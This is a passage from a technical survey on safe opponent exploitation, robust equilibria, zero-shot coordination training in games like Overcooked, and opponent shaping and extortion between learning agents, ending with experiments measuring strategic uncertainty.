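This is positive only if c is above 1/1.4, or about 0.71. If she thinks the model is right with probability 0.9, always showing heads earns her an average of 0.26 a round. If she thinks it is right with probability 0.5, the same policy loses an average of 0.3 a round, and she should go back to 50:50.

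The *restricted Nash response*, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in 2007, extends this calculation to larger zero-sum games. The agent finds an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability c and can otherwise play as it likes. This gives equilibrium play when c is 0 and the best response to the model when c is 1. Ganzfried notes in *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) that a restricted Nash response is also the best response to the model among all policies whose exploitability stays below some limit. However, the agent has to choose c and solve a new game for each value of c.

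In matching pennies, each extra 0.1 of risk adds the same 0.04 of gain, so the restricted response jumps from 50:50 to all heads as c passes 0.71, rather than shifting gradually. Showing heads 55% of the time makes sense only if Ann sets a limit on her losses instead of a probability on the model. The tradeoff is better in poker, because an agent can often exploit an opponent's larger mistakes without exposing much of its own play. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that, against one opponent in a small poker game, a restricted response with c = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. The agent had a perfect model in that calculation, so the result shows how much gain an agent gives up by being cautious when its model is right.

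### Safe exploitation

An agent can also limit its risk directly. In a zero-sum game, a policy is *ε-safe* if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the value of the game, which is the expected payoff that equilibrium play guarantees. In matching pennies, Ann's 0.1-safe policies are those that show heads between 45% and 55% of the time. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) proves that an agent that chooses only among ε-safe policies remains ε-safe whatever model or data it uses to choose, even against an opponent that adapts. A bad model can therefore bring the agent's expected payoff to at most ε below the value of the game.

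The agent still has to decide how large ε should be. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes an early method by McCracken and Bowling, whose agent adjusts ε after each round according to how the opponent's action affected its expected payoff. The agent also receives a small extra allowance each round, such as 1/t in round t. These allowances add up to about 5.2 over 100 rounds and 9.8 over 10,000, so the average per round falls from about 0.05 to 0.001. The guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity, so it offers little protection in a short match.

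Ganzfried and Sandholm removed this weakness by letting the agent risk only what the opponent has already given away. They call an opponent's strategy a *gift* if the agent has at least one equilibrium policy to which that strategy is not a best response. Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, because all of Bob's strategies earn the same against Ann's 50:50 policy. Ann therefore can't exploit him without risking a fall below 0.

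Suppose Bob can also forfeit a round and pay Ann 1. If he does this while she is playing 50:50, she is 1 ahead of what equilibrium play guarantees. She can then show heads for certain in the next round, because this risks exactly 1 and keeps her expected total at 0 or more. When she works out how much she can risk, she must count only the expected value of Bob's action and ignore her own luck. Winning an ordinary round while playing 50:50 doesn't increase the amount she can risk, because Bob made no mistake.

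This kind of safe exploitation can miss most of the profit available against an opponent whose mistakes rarely count as gifts. It also requires an exact equilibrium, which is infeasible to compute in large games. Jeary and Turrini put the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at 10^161. Their version of safe exploitation replaces the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy. If that policy can lose 0.1 a round, the agent may lose that much and still count as safe. An opponent who fails to find the policy's weakness also supplies gifts, so the agent gets more chances to exploit but has a lower guaranteed payoff.

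### Scaling exploitation with the evidence

Li and Huang's method, published in July 2026, bases how much an agent exploits its opponent on how much it has confirmed about that opponent. They tested it mainly in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. The agent begins with equilibrium play and goes through four steps at set points in the match.

1. **Look for departures from equilibrium.** The agent groups similar situations and puts a confidence interval around the frequency of each action. It accepts a departure as real only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
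2. **Build a cautious model.** It assumes the smallest departure that the interval allows, and equilibrium play wherever it has confirmed nothing.
3. **Compute a restricted response.** It tries values of c between 0 and 0.9 and moves up by at most two steps at a time.
4. **Check the whole policy.** It calculates what a perfect opponent could win against this policy, and plays it only if the amount is within a budget, here 0.15 chips a hand.

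The last step doesn't use the model, so an error in the model can reduce the agent's gains but can't make the agent exceed the budget. Li and Huang compared the method with several others against 24 opponents in matches of 800 hands. The gains in the table are expected chips per hand above equilibrium play, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
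| Equilibrium play | 0 | about 0 |
| Full best response once trial hands have proved profitable | 0.034 | not checked |
| Restricted response with c fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Full best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Li and Huang emphasise that their method gained 6.2 times as much as the one that waits for proof of profit, but that is a weak rival. A restricted response with c fixed at 0.5 did almost as well as their method, with slightly less exposure. A stronger argument for the new method is that it checks its exposure before it plays. In a smaller test, fixing c at 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248, well over the budget, and there was nothing to stop the agent from using that policy.

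The check also worked against opponents that tried to defeat it. One recomputed its best response whenever the agent changed its policy. Against it, the agent's expected loss on the worst hand was 0.063 chips, compared with an average of 1.79 for a version with no budget. Another opponent played badly at first, then punished the agent for exploiting it. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 without a budget. Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands across Leduc and two other games and found no loss that exceeded the calculated limit by more than a small numerical tolerance. But the budget applies to each hand separately, so the expected loss could still reach 120 chips over 800 hands.

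The agent missed most of the available profit because confirmation takes so long. To confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, it needs about 1,000 observations, but an 800-hand match gave it only 40 to 155 for each group of situations. In Li and Huang's longer matches against 12 opponents with small, widespread errors, the agent exploited one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, but the agent earned nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation came up too rarely. The method also must search the entire game tree, which no agent can do in full-scale poker.

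An agent may also have to take risks to get the evidence it needs. Guo studies the problem that a player who folds never shows their cards. Suppose an opponent gets 50 strong hands and 50 weak ones, and folds 5 of the strong hands and 25 of the weak ones. The agent sees only the 45 strong hands and 25 weak ones that the opponent didn't fold. If it counts only these, it will conclude that the opponent never folds, and more data of the same kind will make it more certain. If it knows that strong and weak hands are equally common, it can work out the folds by subtraction, but only if it stays in the game long enough to see every hand the opponent didn't fold.

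Guo's agent therefore probes with policies that reveal more hands but stay within the worst-case limit on losses. The number of hands it needs is roughly inversely proportional to how often a safe policy can reach the situation in question. Against simulated opponents that folded too often in the last betting round, probing raised the agent's guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692 over a million hands. These inferences assume that the opponent's policy stays fixed, but the limit on losses holds even if that policy changes.

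If the opponent may change, it can be better for an agent to save some of its allowance for later. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a fixed allowance for departing from a safe policy over a whole session. Before each departure, the agent estimates the immediate danger and what it might gain by using that part of the allowance later. It returns to the safe policy when the opponent's recent actions differ too much from earlier ones. In Leduc poker, the agent captured 78% of valuable opportunities that came late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that did not consider future opportunities. It gained 0.072 on average against weak opponents and lost 0.013 against the worst one. Because the allowance limits distance from the safe policy, it controls losses less directly than Li and Huang's check.

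### When the other agent is not an enemy

Maximin play suits zero-sum games because whatever hurts Ann helps Bob, so a capable Bob has an incentive to bring about her worst case. In the stag hunt, a maximin player takes the hare, which is worth 6 for certain, because hunting the stag could leave her with nothing. But if Ann hunts the stag, Bob would lose 4 himself by taking the hare to spite her. Two maximin players get 6 each when they could have had 10. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they defect forever and get 1 a round instead of the 3 they could get by cooperating.

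*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car and a family waiting to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses instead, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. If both play maximin, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves.

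Two kinds of equilibrium are meant to avoid both extremes. In Ganzfried's *safe equilibrium*, an agent assumes that each opponent acts to harm it with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response in the opponent's own interest. The agent then best-responds to this mixture. In a game of chicken where each driver loses 10 in a crash, one Nash equilibrium has both drivers swerve 90% of the time. A driver can keep to that policy if the chance of a hostile opponent is at most 10%, but should always swerve if it is higher. In some games, the safe equilibrium policy for intermediate values of ε is neither a Nash equilibrium policy nor a maximin one.

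A safe equilibrium exists for every ε, but finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast general method is known. The agent also has to choose ε, and it can lose heavily if the real chance of harm is higher than ε. Ganzfried points out that the harm may come from an opponent that has calculated different payoffs or is following a different equilibrium, not only from one that is malicious or foolish. An agent can therefore make ε larger when it suspects that it and the opponent disagree about the facts.

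Lanzetti and colleagues limit how far the other players' behaviour may deviate, instead of limiting the chance that they are hostile. In their *strategically robust equilibrium*, each player chooses the policy with the best worst-case payoff when the others may deviate from their equilibrium behaviour by up to a distance ε. When each player has only a few distinct actions, this distance can be the amount of probability moved from one action to another. With ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with a large enough ε it becomes maximin play. Each player is guaranteed at least the worst-case payoff as long as the others stay within ε. Such equilibria exist whenever Nash equilibria are guaranteed to exist, and computing them is no harder in the worst case than computing Nash equilibria.

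For any ε from 0.11 to 0.65, the only strategically robust equilibrium of the crossing game is for the car to slow down and the family to wait. This is what many human drivers would do, but neither Nash equilibrium nor maximin play leads to it. If at least 3% of families cross unexpectedly, slowing down gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining its speed. But in a two-player zero-sum game, changing ε makes no difference because the equilibrium policies are already maximin.

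In the stag hunt, two hunters who expect each other to cooperate can keep hunting the stag under both concepts as long as their doubt, ε, is at most 0.4. The limit is the same for an ordinary best response.

Caution can increase cooperation if the cooperative action is the safe one. In Lanzetti and colleagues' free-rider game, a public good is worth 1 to each of two players. It needs only one contributor, and each contributor gives up 0.4. In the Nash equilibrium where both players randomise, each contributes 60% of the time and gets 0.6 on average. If each guards against the other contributing 10 percentage points less often than expected, both contribute 70% of the time and get 0.63 on average. In the stag hunt, the safe action is to take the hare, so the same caution discourages cooperation.

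### Caution about the environment

Separate methods exist for an agent that doubts its model of the environment. In a *robust Markov game*, a version of the stochastic game, each agent considers a set of possible environments around its best estimate and judges its policy by how it performs in the worst of them. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for this with a game between a fisherman and the officers who try to prevent illegal fishing. In the non-robust equilibrium, the fisherman ends up losing his licence when one parameter of the environment is 0.049 but is never punished when it is 0.051. The robust equilibrium is the same for both values.

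The robustness covers only uncertainty about the environment. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026), for example, takes the worst case over environments but defines equilibrium by assuming that the other agents keep their policies fixed.

Suppose a stag could be worth anything from 7 to 13 to each hunter. Hunting the stag together is still a robust equilibrium, because even 7 is more than the 6 they expect from a hare. But allowing for uncertainty about the stag's value doesn't protect Ann if Bob hunts the hare, in which case she gets nothing. Maximin play protects her against Bob's choice by sending her after a hare, but it doesn't help if hares turn out to be scarce and her estimate of 6 is wrong. Tests can also overlook one of these two kinds of error. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025), a robust learner did better than an ordinary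 one against an adversary that chose the worst environment, but that result doesn't show how either would cope with a partner who departs from equilibrium.

Caution about the environment can also lower a player's profit. Crespi, Radi and Rocca (2020), in *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games*, measure this loss as the extra profit a player would make by becoming less uncertain while the others' actions stay the same. This measure can miss losses from failed cooperation. If Ann and Bob both fear that a stag may be worth only 5, both take the hare, which is worth 6. If only Ann learned that the stag is worth 10, she would gain nothing, because Bob would still take the hare. Yet each would gain 4 if they hunted the stag together.

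Guarding against uncertainty about payoffs can also increase uncertainty about what the other agent will do. Crespi and colleagues describe two competing firms whose game has a single equilibrium when both know their payoffs. When the firms guard against the worst possible payoffs, the game can have several equilibria, including some in which the two produce different amounts, so each firm has to guess which equilibrium its rival has in mind.

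### A rule of thumb for joining others

When an agent must decide whether to join a group effort and knows little about the others, it can treat every possible share of joiners as equally likely and choose the best response. This rule of thumb comes from Morris and Shin's model, which economists call a *global game*, where the player at the cutoff between joining and staying out holds this belief. The rule also works for small groups. With N other players, the agent assigns probability 1/(N + 1) to each number of joiners from 0 to N.

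In the stag hunt, the uniform rule and maximin play both recommend the hare. If a hare is worth only 4, maximin play still recommends it, but the uniform rule recommends the stag, because Ann expects 5 from the stag if Bob goes for it with probability 0.5.

The rule's recommendation also depends on how many others have to join. Suppose Ann is one of ten hunters, with the same payoffs of 10, 6 and 0. If the hunt needs at least seven of the other nine, it succeeds in three of the ten equally likely cases, so hunting the stag has an expected payoff of 3 and she should take the hare. If it needs only three others, it succeeds in seven cases, so the expected payoff rises to 7 and she should hunt the stag.

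The rule doesn't guarantee a minimum payoff. Even at the cutoff, the belief is right only when private differences are small compared with the players' uncertainty about their common situation. In one of Morris and Shin's examples with larger private differences, an indifferent player whose own cost of joining is 0.5 sees a 44% chance that fewer than half of the players will join if costs average 0.2, and a 56% chance if they average 0.8. An agent that knows something about the others' costs should adjust its belief accordingly.

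The rule is most useful at a first meeting, when Ann has no record of Bob's choices. Once she has seen him hunt, she should replace the 0.5 with her own estimate of p, because groups of people with identical payoffs can settle on either animal. If the two will meet every week, she may also have reason to try the stag before the rule recommends it. She loses 6 if one attempt fails, and two later weeks of hunting the stag together would more than make up for that.

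## How to train for unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar environments

A designer can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by varying the partners it trains with, the environments it trains in, or both. Varied partners expose the agent to different ways of doing a familiar task, while varied environments expose it to situations that call for different plans. Most of this research uses cooperative games and is called *zero-shot coordination*, which means that an agent has to work well with a partner it has never met, without practicing together first.

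### Why self-play produces private conventions

In self-play, copies of one agent play every role, so the agent learns to work only with itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a score of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs usually settle on different levers, so when two of them meet they average 1/9, or about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever.

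Their remedy, *other-play*, pairs the agent in training with a copy whose view of the game has undergone a random relabelling. The agent maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. Any of the nine equal levers is now worth 0.11 to the agent, so it learns to pull the odd one. The designer has to know the game's symmetries in advance, and the method can't help if all ten levers pay the same. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes the general point that removing arbitrary conventions doesn't by itself settle what the agents should coordinate on.

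### Varying the partner

Researchers usually test coordination in a simulated version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots and share the reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this test and found that agents trained without human data played very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a model of a human player.

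In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a pool of partners instead of a single one. The method first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves each one at the start, middle and end of its training. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole pool, whose members no longer change. The partners vary in their conventions because they were trained separately, and in skill because they were saved at different stages.

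The differences in skill among training partners mattered a great deal. When paired with a model of a human player, agents trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents whose pool contained only fully trained partners. With a partner that moved at random, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0 soups, respectively. In a study with 114 people, agents trained with the full method also scored higher than agents trained through self-play or with a model of human play.

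A training pool can still lack the kind of partner the agent later meets. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish, so every partner trained to maximise reward cooks it. An agent trained with these partners spoils the tomato soup of a person who dislikes onions. Adding more partners may not help much. In *PopGen* (2026), larger and more diverse pools raised the reward with new partners, but the gains levelled off beyond four partners.

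### Unfamiliar partners create unfamiliar situations

An agent may also fail with an unfamiliar partner because the partner leads it into a situation it never saw in training. For example, a cook who leaves plates on several counters can confuse an agent even if the two agree on who does what. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated this cause from failure to coordinate by letting agents practise from unfamiliar starting positions. They collected these positions from games between different agents, but each agent still trained only with itself.

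In an *Overcooked* kitchen called Counter Circuit, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 163 points when paired with themselves and 59 when paired with each other. Agents trained from varied starting positions averaged 184 and 140. Gessler and colleagues attribute most of the original failures in *Overcooked* to agents encountering too few situations in training, although in one kitchen agents trained from varied positions still scored 71 points less with each other than with themselves.

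They then built harder kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe, so the cooks have to communicate. In one of these, agents trained from varied starting positions averaged 161 points when paired with copies of themselves and −55 when paired with each other. Practice in more situations had not given them a common code. Both a low score with a new partner and an improvement are therefore ambiguous evidence. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varies the partner by altering the environment, blocking some states so that agents experience a range of imperfect partner policies.

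### Varying the environment

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked whether varied environments could replace varied partners altogether. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains a single agent by self-play in an environment that changes every episode.

The first test of CEC used a small grid where two players earn points while they occupy different target squares. Players trained by self-play on one fixed grid often failed with strangers, meaning partners they had not trained with, because each pair had its own rule about who goes where. Players trained with Fictitious Co-Play did better with strangers on that grid but failed when the target squares moved. CEC agents had never seen the fixed grid, but they scored 0.931 with strangers on it, compared with 0.955 for a player that responds perfectly.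 They scored 0.966 on randomly generated grids.

For *Overcooked*, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable kitchens. They trained every method for 3 billion steps and tested it in two sets of kitchens: the five standard ones, which the other methods had trained in but CEC had not, and 100 generated ones that were new to every method. CEC scored higher than the other methods with new partners in both sets. One of those methods, E3T, is a form of self-play that adds random moves to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict its partner. E3T and Fictitious Co-Play both scored zero in the 100 generated kitchens.

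The generator made the test kitchens by taking the walls from the five standard kitchens and moving the pots, ingredients, plates and delivery points, so a "new" kitchen usually had a familiar floor plan. The agents' success shows that they could handle rearranged kitchens, but not that they could handle any kitchen.

Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. CEC scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. People still rated CEC as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC learned a general norm of keeping out of the way, and that adapting to a person with a poor plan can lower the score.

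Training CEC for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen raised its score with new partners in that kitchen but lowered it in the generated kitchens. Combining environment variety with E3T's noisy partners gave an average score of 28 in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for CEC alone. Jha and colleagues suspected that the combination needed a larger network and longer training.

### Varying both

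Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found an effective way to combine varied partners with varied environments, called Cross Environment Co-Play (CECP). First, several agents train separately by self-play across generated environments. A new agent then trains across the same range of environments with six of these agents as partners, including early and middle versions of each. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends on both its partner's move and how the kitchen works.

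Researchers used a foraging game to test the two kinds of novelty separately. The game has two goals, and two players score by reaching the same one and staying there. The researchers held back some goal positions and some partners until the test.

| Method | Partners in training | Environments in training | New partner and new goals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | One | Fails |
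| Fictitious Co-Play | A varied pool | One | Fails |
| CEC | Copies of itself | Many | About half of CECP's score |
| CECP | A varied pool | Many | Best |

CEC handled new goals well with a familiar partner, so its losses in the last column came mainly from playing with an unfamiliar one. In *Overcooked*, CECP had the highest average score with new partners in the five standard kitchens, although it had never trained in them. It also beat CEC in 100 generated kitchens, where all the methods trained in a single kitchen failed.

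In the human test, 73 people each played one game with each of six methods, in one of two kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than the others, and people rated it as the most adaptive. The comparison didn't include E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people in the earlier study. CECP also needs seven times as much training experience as one CEC agent, because it trains six partners and a final agent for 3 billion steps each.

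Zhang and colleagues report that scores with new partners fell clearly when they removed the prediction task. Greater variety among the training partners doesn't alone explain the method's scores with new partners. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, its training pool averaged 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's pool and well below the 0.43 of a rival method designed for diversity.

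### Whether the two skills are separable

An agent can learn to work with unfamiliar partners without learning to handle unfamiliar environments, and vice versa. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play on one grid learned to work with new partners but failed when the targets moved. CEC agents learned to find new goals but had trouble with new partners. Yet in Jha and colleagues' experiments, varying only the environment also improved play with new partners.

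One likely explanation is that varied environments remove only some conventions. "I take the top square" stops working once the squares move around, but "we both go to the left-hand goal" works wherever the goals are, provided that both players follow it, so self-play does not discourage it. Other-play breaks such conventions by relabelling the game differently for each player, whereas both cooks in a generated kitchen see the same layout. Zhang and colleagues also found surviving conventions among their CEC agents in *Overcooked*, where, in the same position, some tended to circle the kitchen clockwise and others anticlockwise.

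The skills also mix inside the trained network. A simple classifier could identify a partner's stage of training from CECP's internal activity, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same test on CEC found nothing similar. CECP also acted differently depending on the partner's skill. In one position, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, relying on the partner to finish that soup, but walked to a fuller pot if the partner was a beginner. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the network captures general skill rather than detailed intentions, and they leave separating its information about partners from its information about environments to future work. Nobody can yet change the partner in CECP's internal model while keeping the kitchen the same, which a designer could do if the two were separate variables.

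### Asking a language model for a compatible policy

A recent alternative needs no pool of partners. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it. The models could test their programs only in self-play, but were told to make them coordinate well with programs that others had written independently.

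These programs achieved the best scores with unfamiliar partners in all six of the harder kitchens from *OvercookedV2*. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 145 with themselves and −81 with each other, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 and 172. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. When the instructions asked for the highest self-play score, stronger models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with themselves and with each other. According to its records, Claude Fable 5.1 invented a small pool of alternative partners to test its program against.

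Some of this success could come from knowledge that the models share. Both Claude models could name all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could name none, and its programs still beat every earlier method. Models trained on similar text may also favor the same conventions. This would help their programs work together, but it would make their success weaker evidence that they can work with people. Chirra and colleagues tested their programs with bots trained on human games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and the best program roughly matched the strongest earlier method. They did not test the programs with people.

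### Learning to infer a co-player

The players in all these games want the same thing. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied varied partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests conflict. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. The environment never changed, so the training varied only the strategic uncertainty.

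The agents were small neural networks with a memory of the current 100-round episode. Each played half its episodes with another learning agent and half with a simple random player. Each simple player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent didn't know which partner it was facing, so to do well it had to infer this from the moves and adjust within the episode, with no change to its weights. The network does implicitly what a Bayesian agent does when it updates explicit probabilities for each type of partner.

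Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, under both a standard learning method and a new one that uses self-prediction. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple players or told each agent what kind of player it was facing, the agents defected. Cooperation here therefore required uncertainty about the partner, which is surprising because more information usually helps a player.

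The explanation has three steps, which the researchers tested one at a time.

1. **Varied opponents teach adaptation.** An agent trained only against the simple players learned to find a good reply to each within an episode.
2. **Adaptation invites extortion.** A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to steer it into cooperating on unequal terms.
3. **Mutual extortion leads to cooperation.** When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperating more.

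For example, Ann can extort Bob by defecting whenever he has just defected and cooperating 60% of the time when he has just cooperated. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each time Bob cooperates, he loses 1 now and gains an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the next round, so his best reply is to cooperate every time. He then averages 0.2 a round and Ann averages 1.4. If Bob also makes his cooperation depend on hers, Ann has a reason to cooperate more often, and full cooperation would give each of them 1 a round.

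An agent that already knows it is facing another learner does not need to adapt during the episode, so its partner has less chance to influence its behaviour. This would explain why agents that knew whom they faced defected. The last step, in which extorting agents learn to cooperate, is also fragile. With the standard learning method, pairs at first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into defection. The experiments used one game and very small networks, so Weis and colleagues' suggestion that the same process could make large language models cooperate is still a conjecture.

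### Opponent shaping

Ann's extortion of Bob is a simple case of *opponent shaping*, in which an agent acts so as to change what another agent learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the opponent's parameters θ₂ were fixed. An early shaping method called LOLA, from 2018, instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, which depends on θ₁. LOLA has to know how the opponent learns, and it looks only one step ahead. Later methods avoid both problems by treating a long stretch of the opponent's training as a single game, and learning from experience which behaviour pays off over the whole stretch.

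*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this second approach to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, played 20-round episodes. The opponent saw the last round and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of all earlier outcomes, and updated only after five episodes, so it could learn from how the opponent had changed. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

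| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper did equally well against opponents that started out playing differently. An ordinary learner given a summary of past play did not get these results, so the shaper's advantage didn't come only from having more information.

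The opponents, however, were very easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent could have guaranteed itself 1 a round by always defecting, yet it kept cooperating for 0.10. In matching pennies, it could have averaged 0 by choosing at random. Bob gained something by giving in to Ann's extortion, but these learners did far worse than they would have with their safest policies. The results show that a shaper can teach a small, naive learner to play badly, but not how well shaping works on a stronger model that reasons before it acts. The players could also choose only between two single-word actions and could not negotiate or make threats.

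### Extortion or cooperation

Garcia Segura and colleagues accept the objection that shaping can serve extortion as well as cooperation. They used the same algorithm in every row of the table. In the stag hunt, it led both players to hunt the stag instead of the hare, because the shaper gained most when its opponent also hunted the stag. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited its opponent almost totally, and the researchers obtained cooperation only by changing the shaper's objective.

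Weis and colleagues describe a more hopeful case, in which agents that try to extort each other end up cooperating, but this depends on each being able to shape the other. A naive agent can't check a capable one in this way. Freezing an agent's weights after training doesn't remove the danger of extortion either, because the victim in their second step was a frozen network that adapted only within the episode.

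Limiting losses is a better safeguard against extortion than refusing to adapt. Refusing would also protect an agent, but it would give up the flexibility that helps with unfamiliar partners and that led to cooperation in these experiments. An agent that returned to its maximin policy whenever its average payoff fell well below the level that policy guarantees would have avoided most of the losses in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. This rule would not have stopped Ann from taking 1.4 while Bob got 0.2, because Bob's guaranteed payoff is 0. To get a fairer share, Bob would have to turn down an offer that is better than nothing, and Ann would have to learn that he does.

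## How to test whether an agent distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty

Training with either varied partners or varied environments can raise an agent's score with new partners, so a higher score doesn't show that the agent separates its uncertainty about partners from its uncertainty about the world. Experimental economists test for this distinction in people more directly, by offering two choices with the same payoffs and probabilities and changing only whether chance or another person decides the outcome. Ann's stag hunt and her lottery ticket make such a pair if the probability on the ticket equals her estimate of p.

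To compare the two, an experimenter finds the *certainty equivalent* of each, which is the sure amount that a person values as much as the uncertain option. If Ann cares only about her average payoff, a ticket with a 70% chance of paying 10 has a certainty equivalent of 7, and so does hunting the stag with Bob if she thinks he is 70% likely to join her. If her certainty equivalent for the ticket is 6.5, she is slightly averse to risk. If it is only 5.5 for the hunt, the further difference of 1 comes either from a dislike of depending on Bob or from thinking he is less likely to join than she stated.

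The matched pair measures Ann's attitude to the source of the uncertainty. She can give equal certainty equivalents without confusing Bob with a lottery, because pooling the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't make her choice any worse when she only chooses once. To find out whether she holds separate beliefs about Bob and the world, the experimenter also has to change only Bob or only the world and see which of her beliefs change.

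### Coordination games and lotteries

*Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2009) proposed certainty equivalents as a measure of strategic uncertainty. The figures below come from their 2004 working paper of the same title, which covers 174 people in computerised sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona and 86 in sessions run by hand in Cologne. Participants chose between a sure amount, from €1.50 to €15, and an option that paid either €15 or nothing. In the lottery, the option paid €15 with probability 2/3. In the coordination games, it paid €15 if enough members of the participant's group also chose it. The table shows the results for 56 people in Frankfurt who played in groups of four.

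| Condition for receiving €15 | Highest sure amount turned down, on average |
|---|---|
| Winning a lottery with a 2/3 chance | €7.56 |
| At least one of the three others joins | €9.27 |
| At least two of the three others join | €6.62 |
| All three others join | €4.88 |

People who avoided risk in the lottery also tended to avoid the coordination games. But the amounts people accepted varied more in the games than in the lottery, because they differed in their beliefs about the others as well as in their taste for risk. The chance of success also differed between groups. When five of seven people had to join and the sure alternative was €7.50, it was 13% with people drawn from the Frankfurt sessions, 68% with those from Cologne and 83% with the 28 from Barcelona.

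These amounts aren't quite certainty equivalents of a single game, because everyone in the group faced the same sure alternative, and raising it made the others less likely to join. In Frankfurt, a group of four that needed three joiners had an 88% chance of success when the alternative was €4.50 and a 27% chance when it was €7.50. The comparison with the lottery therefore mixes people's attitude to strategic uncertainty with their beliefs about a game that changes with the alternative.

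### Separating beliefs from attitudes

In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) asked 228 participants in Berlin for certainty equivalents, the sure payments they considered as good as taking part in a lottery or game. These answers had no effect on how the other participants played. The study used lotteries with known probabilities, lotteries with unknown probabilities, and two games. In every lottery and game, one option paid €20 or €15 and the other paid €25 or €5. One game was a stag hunt. The other was a two-player market-entry game, where each player does better if the partner chooses the opposite action.

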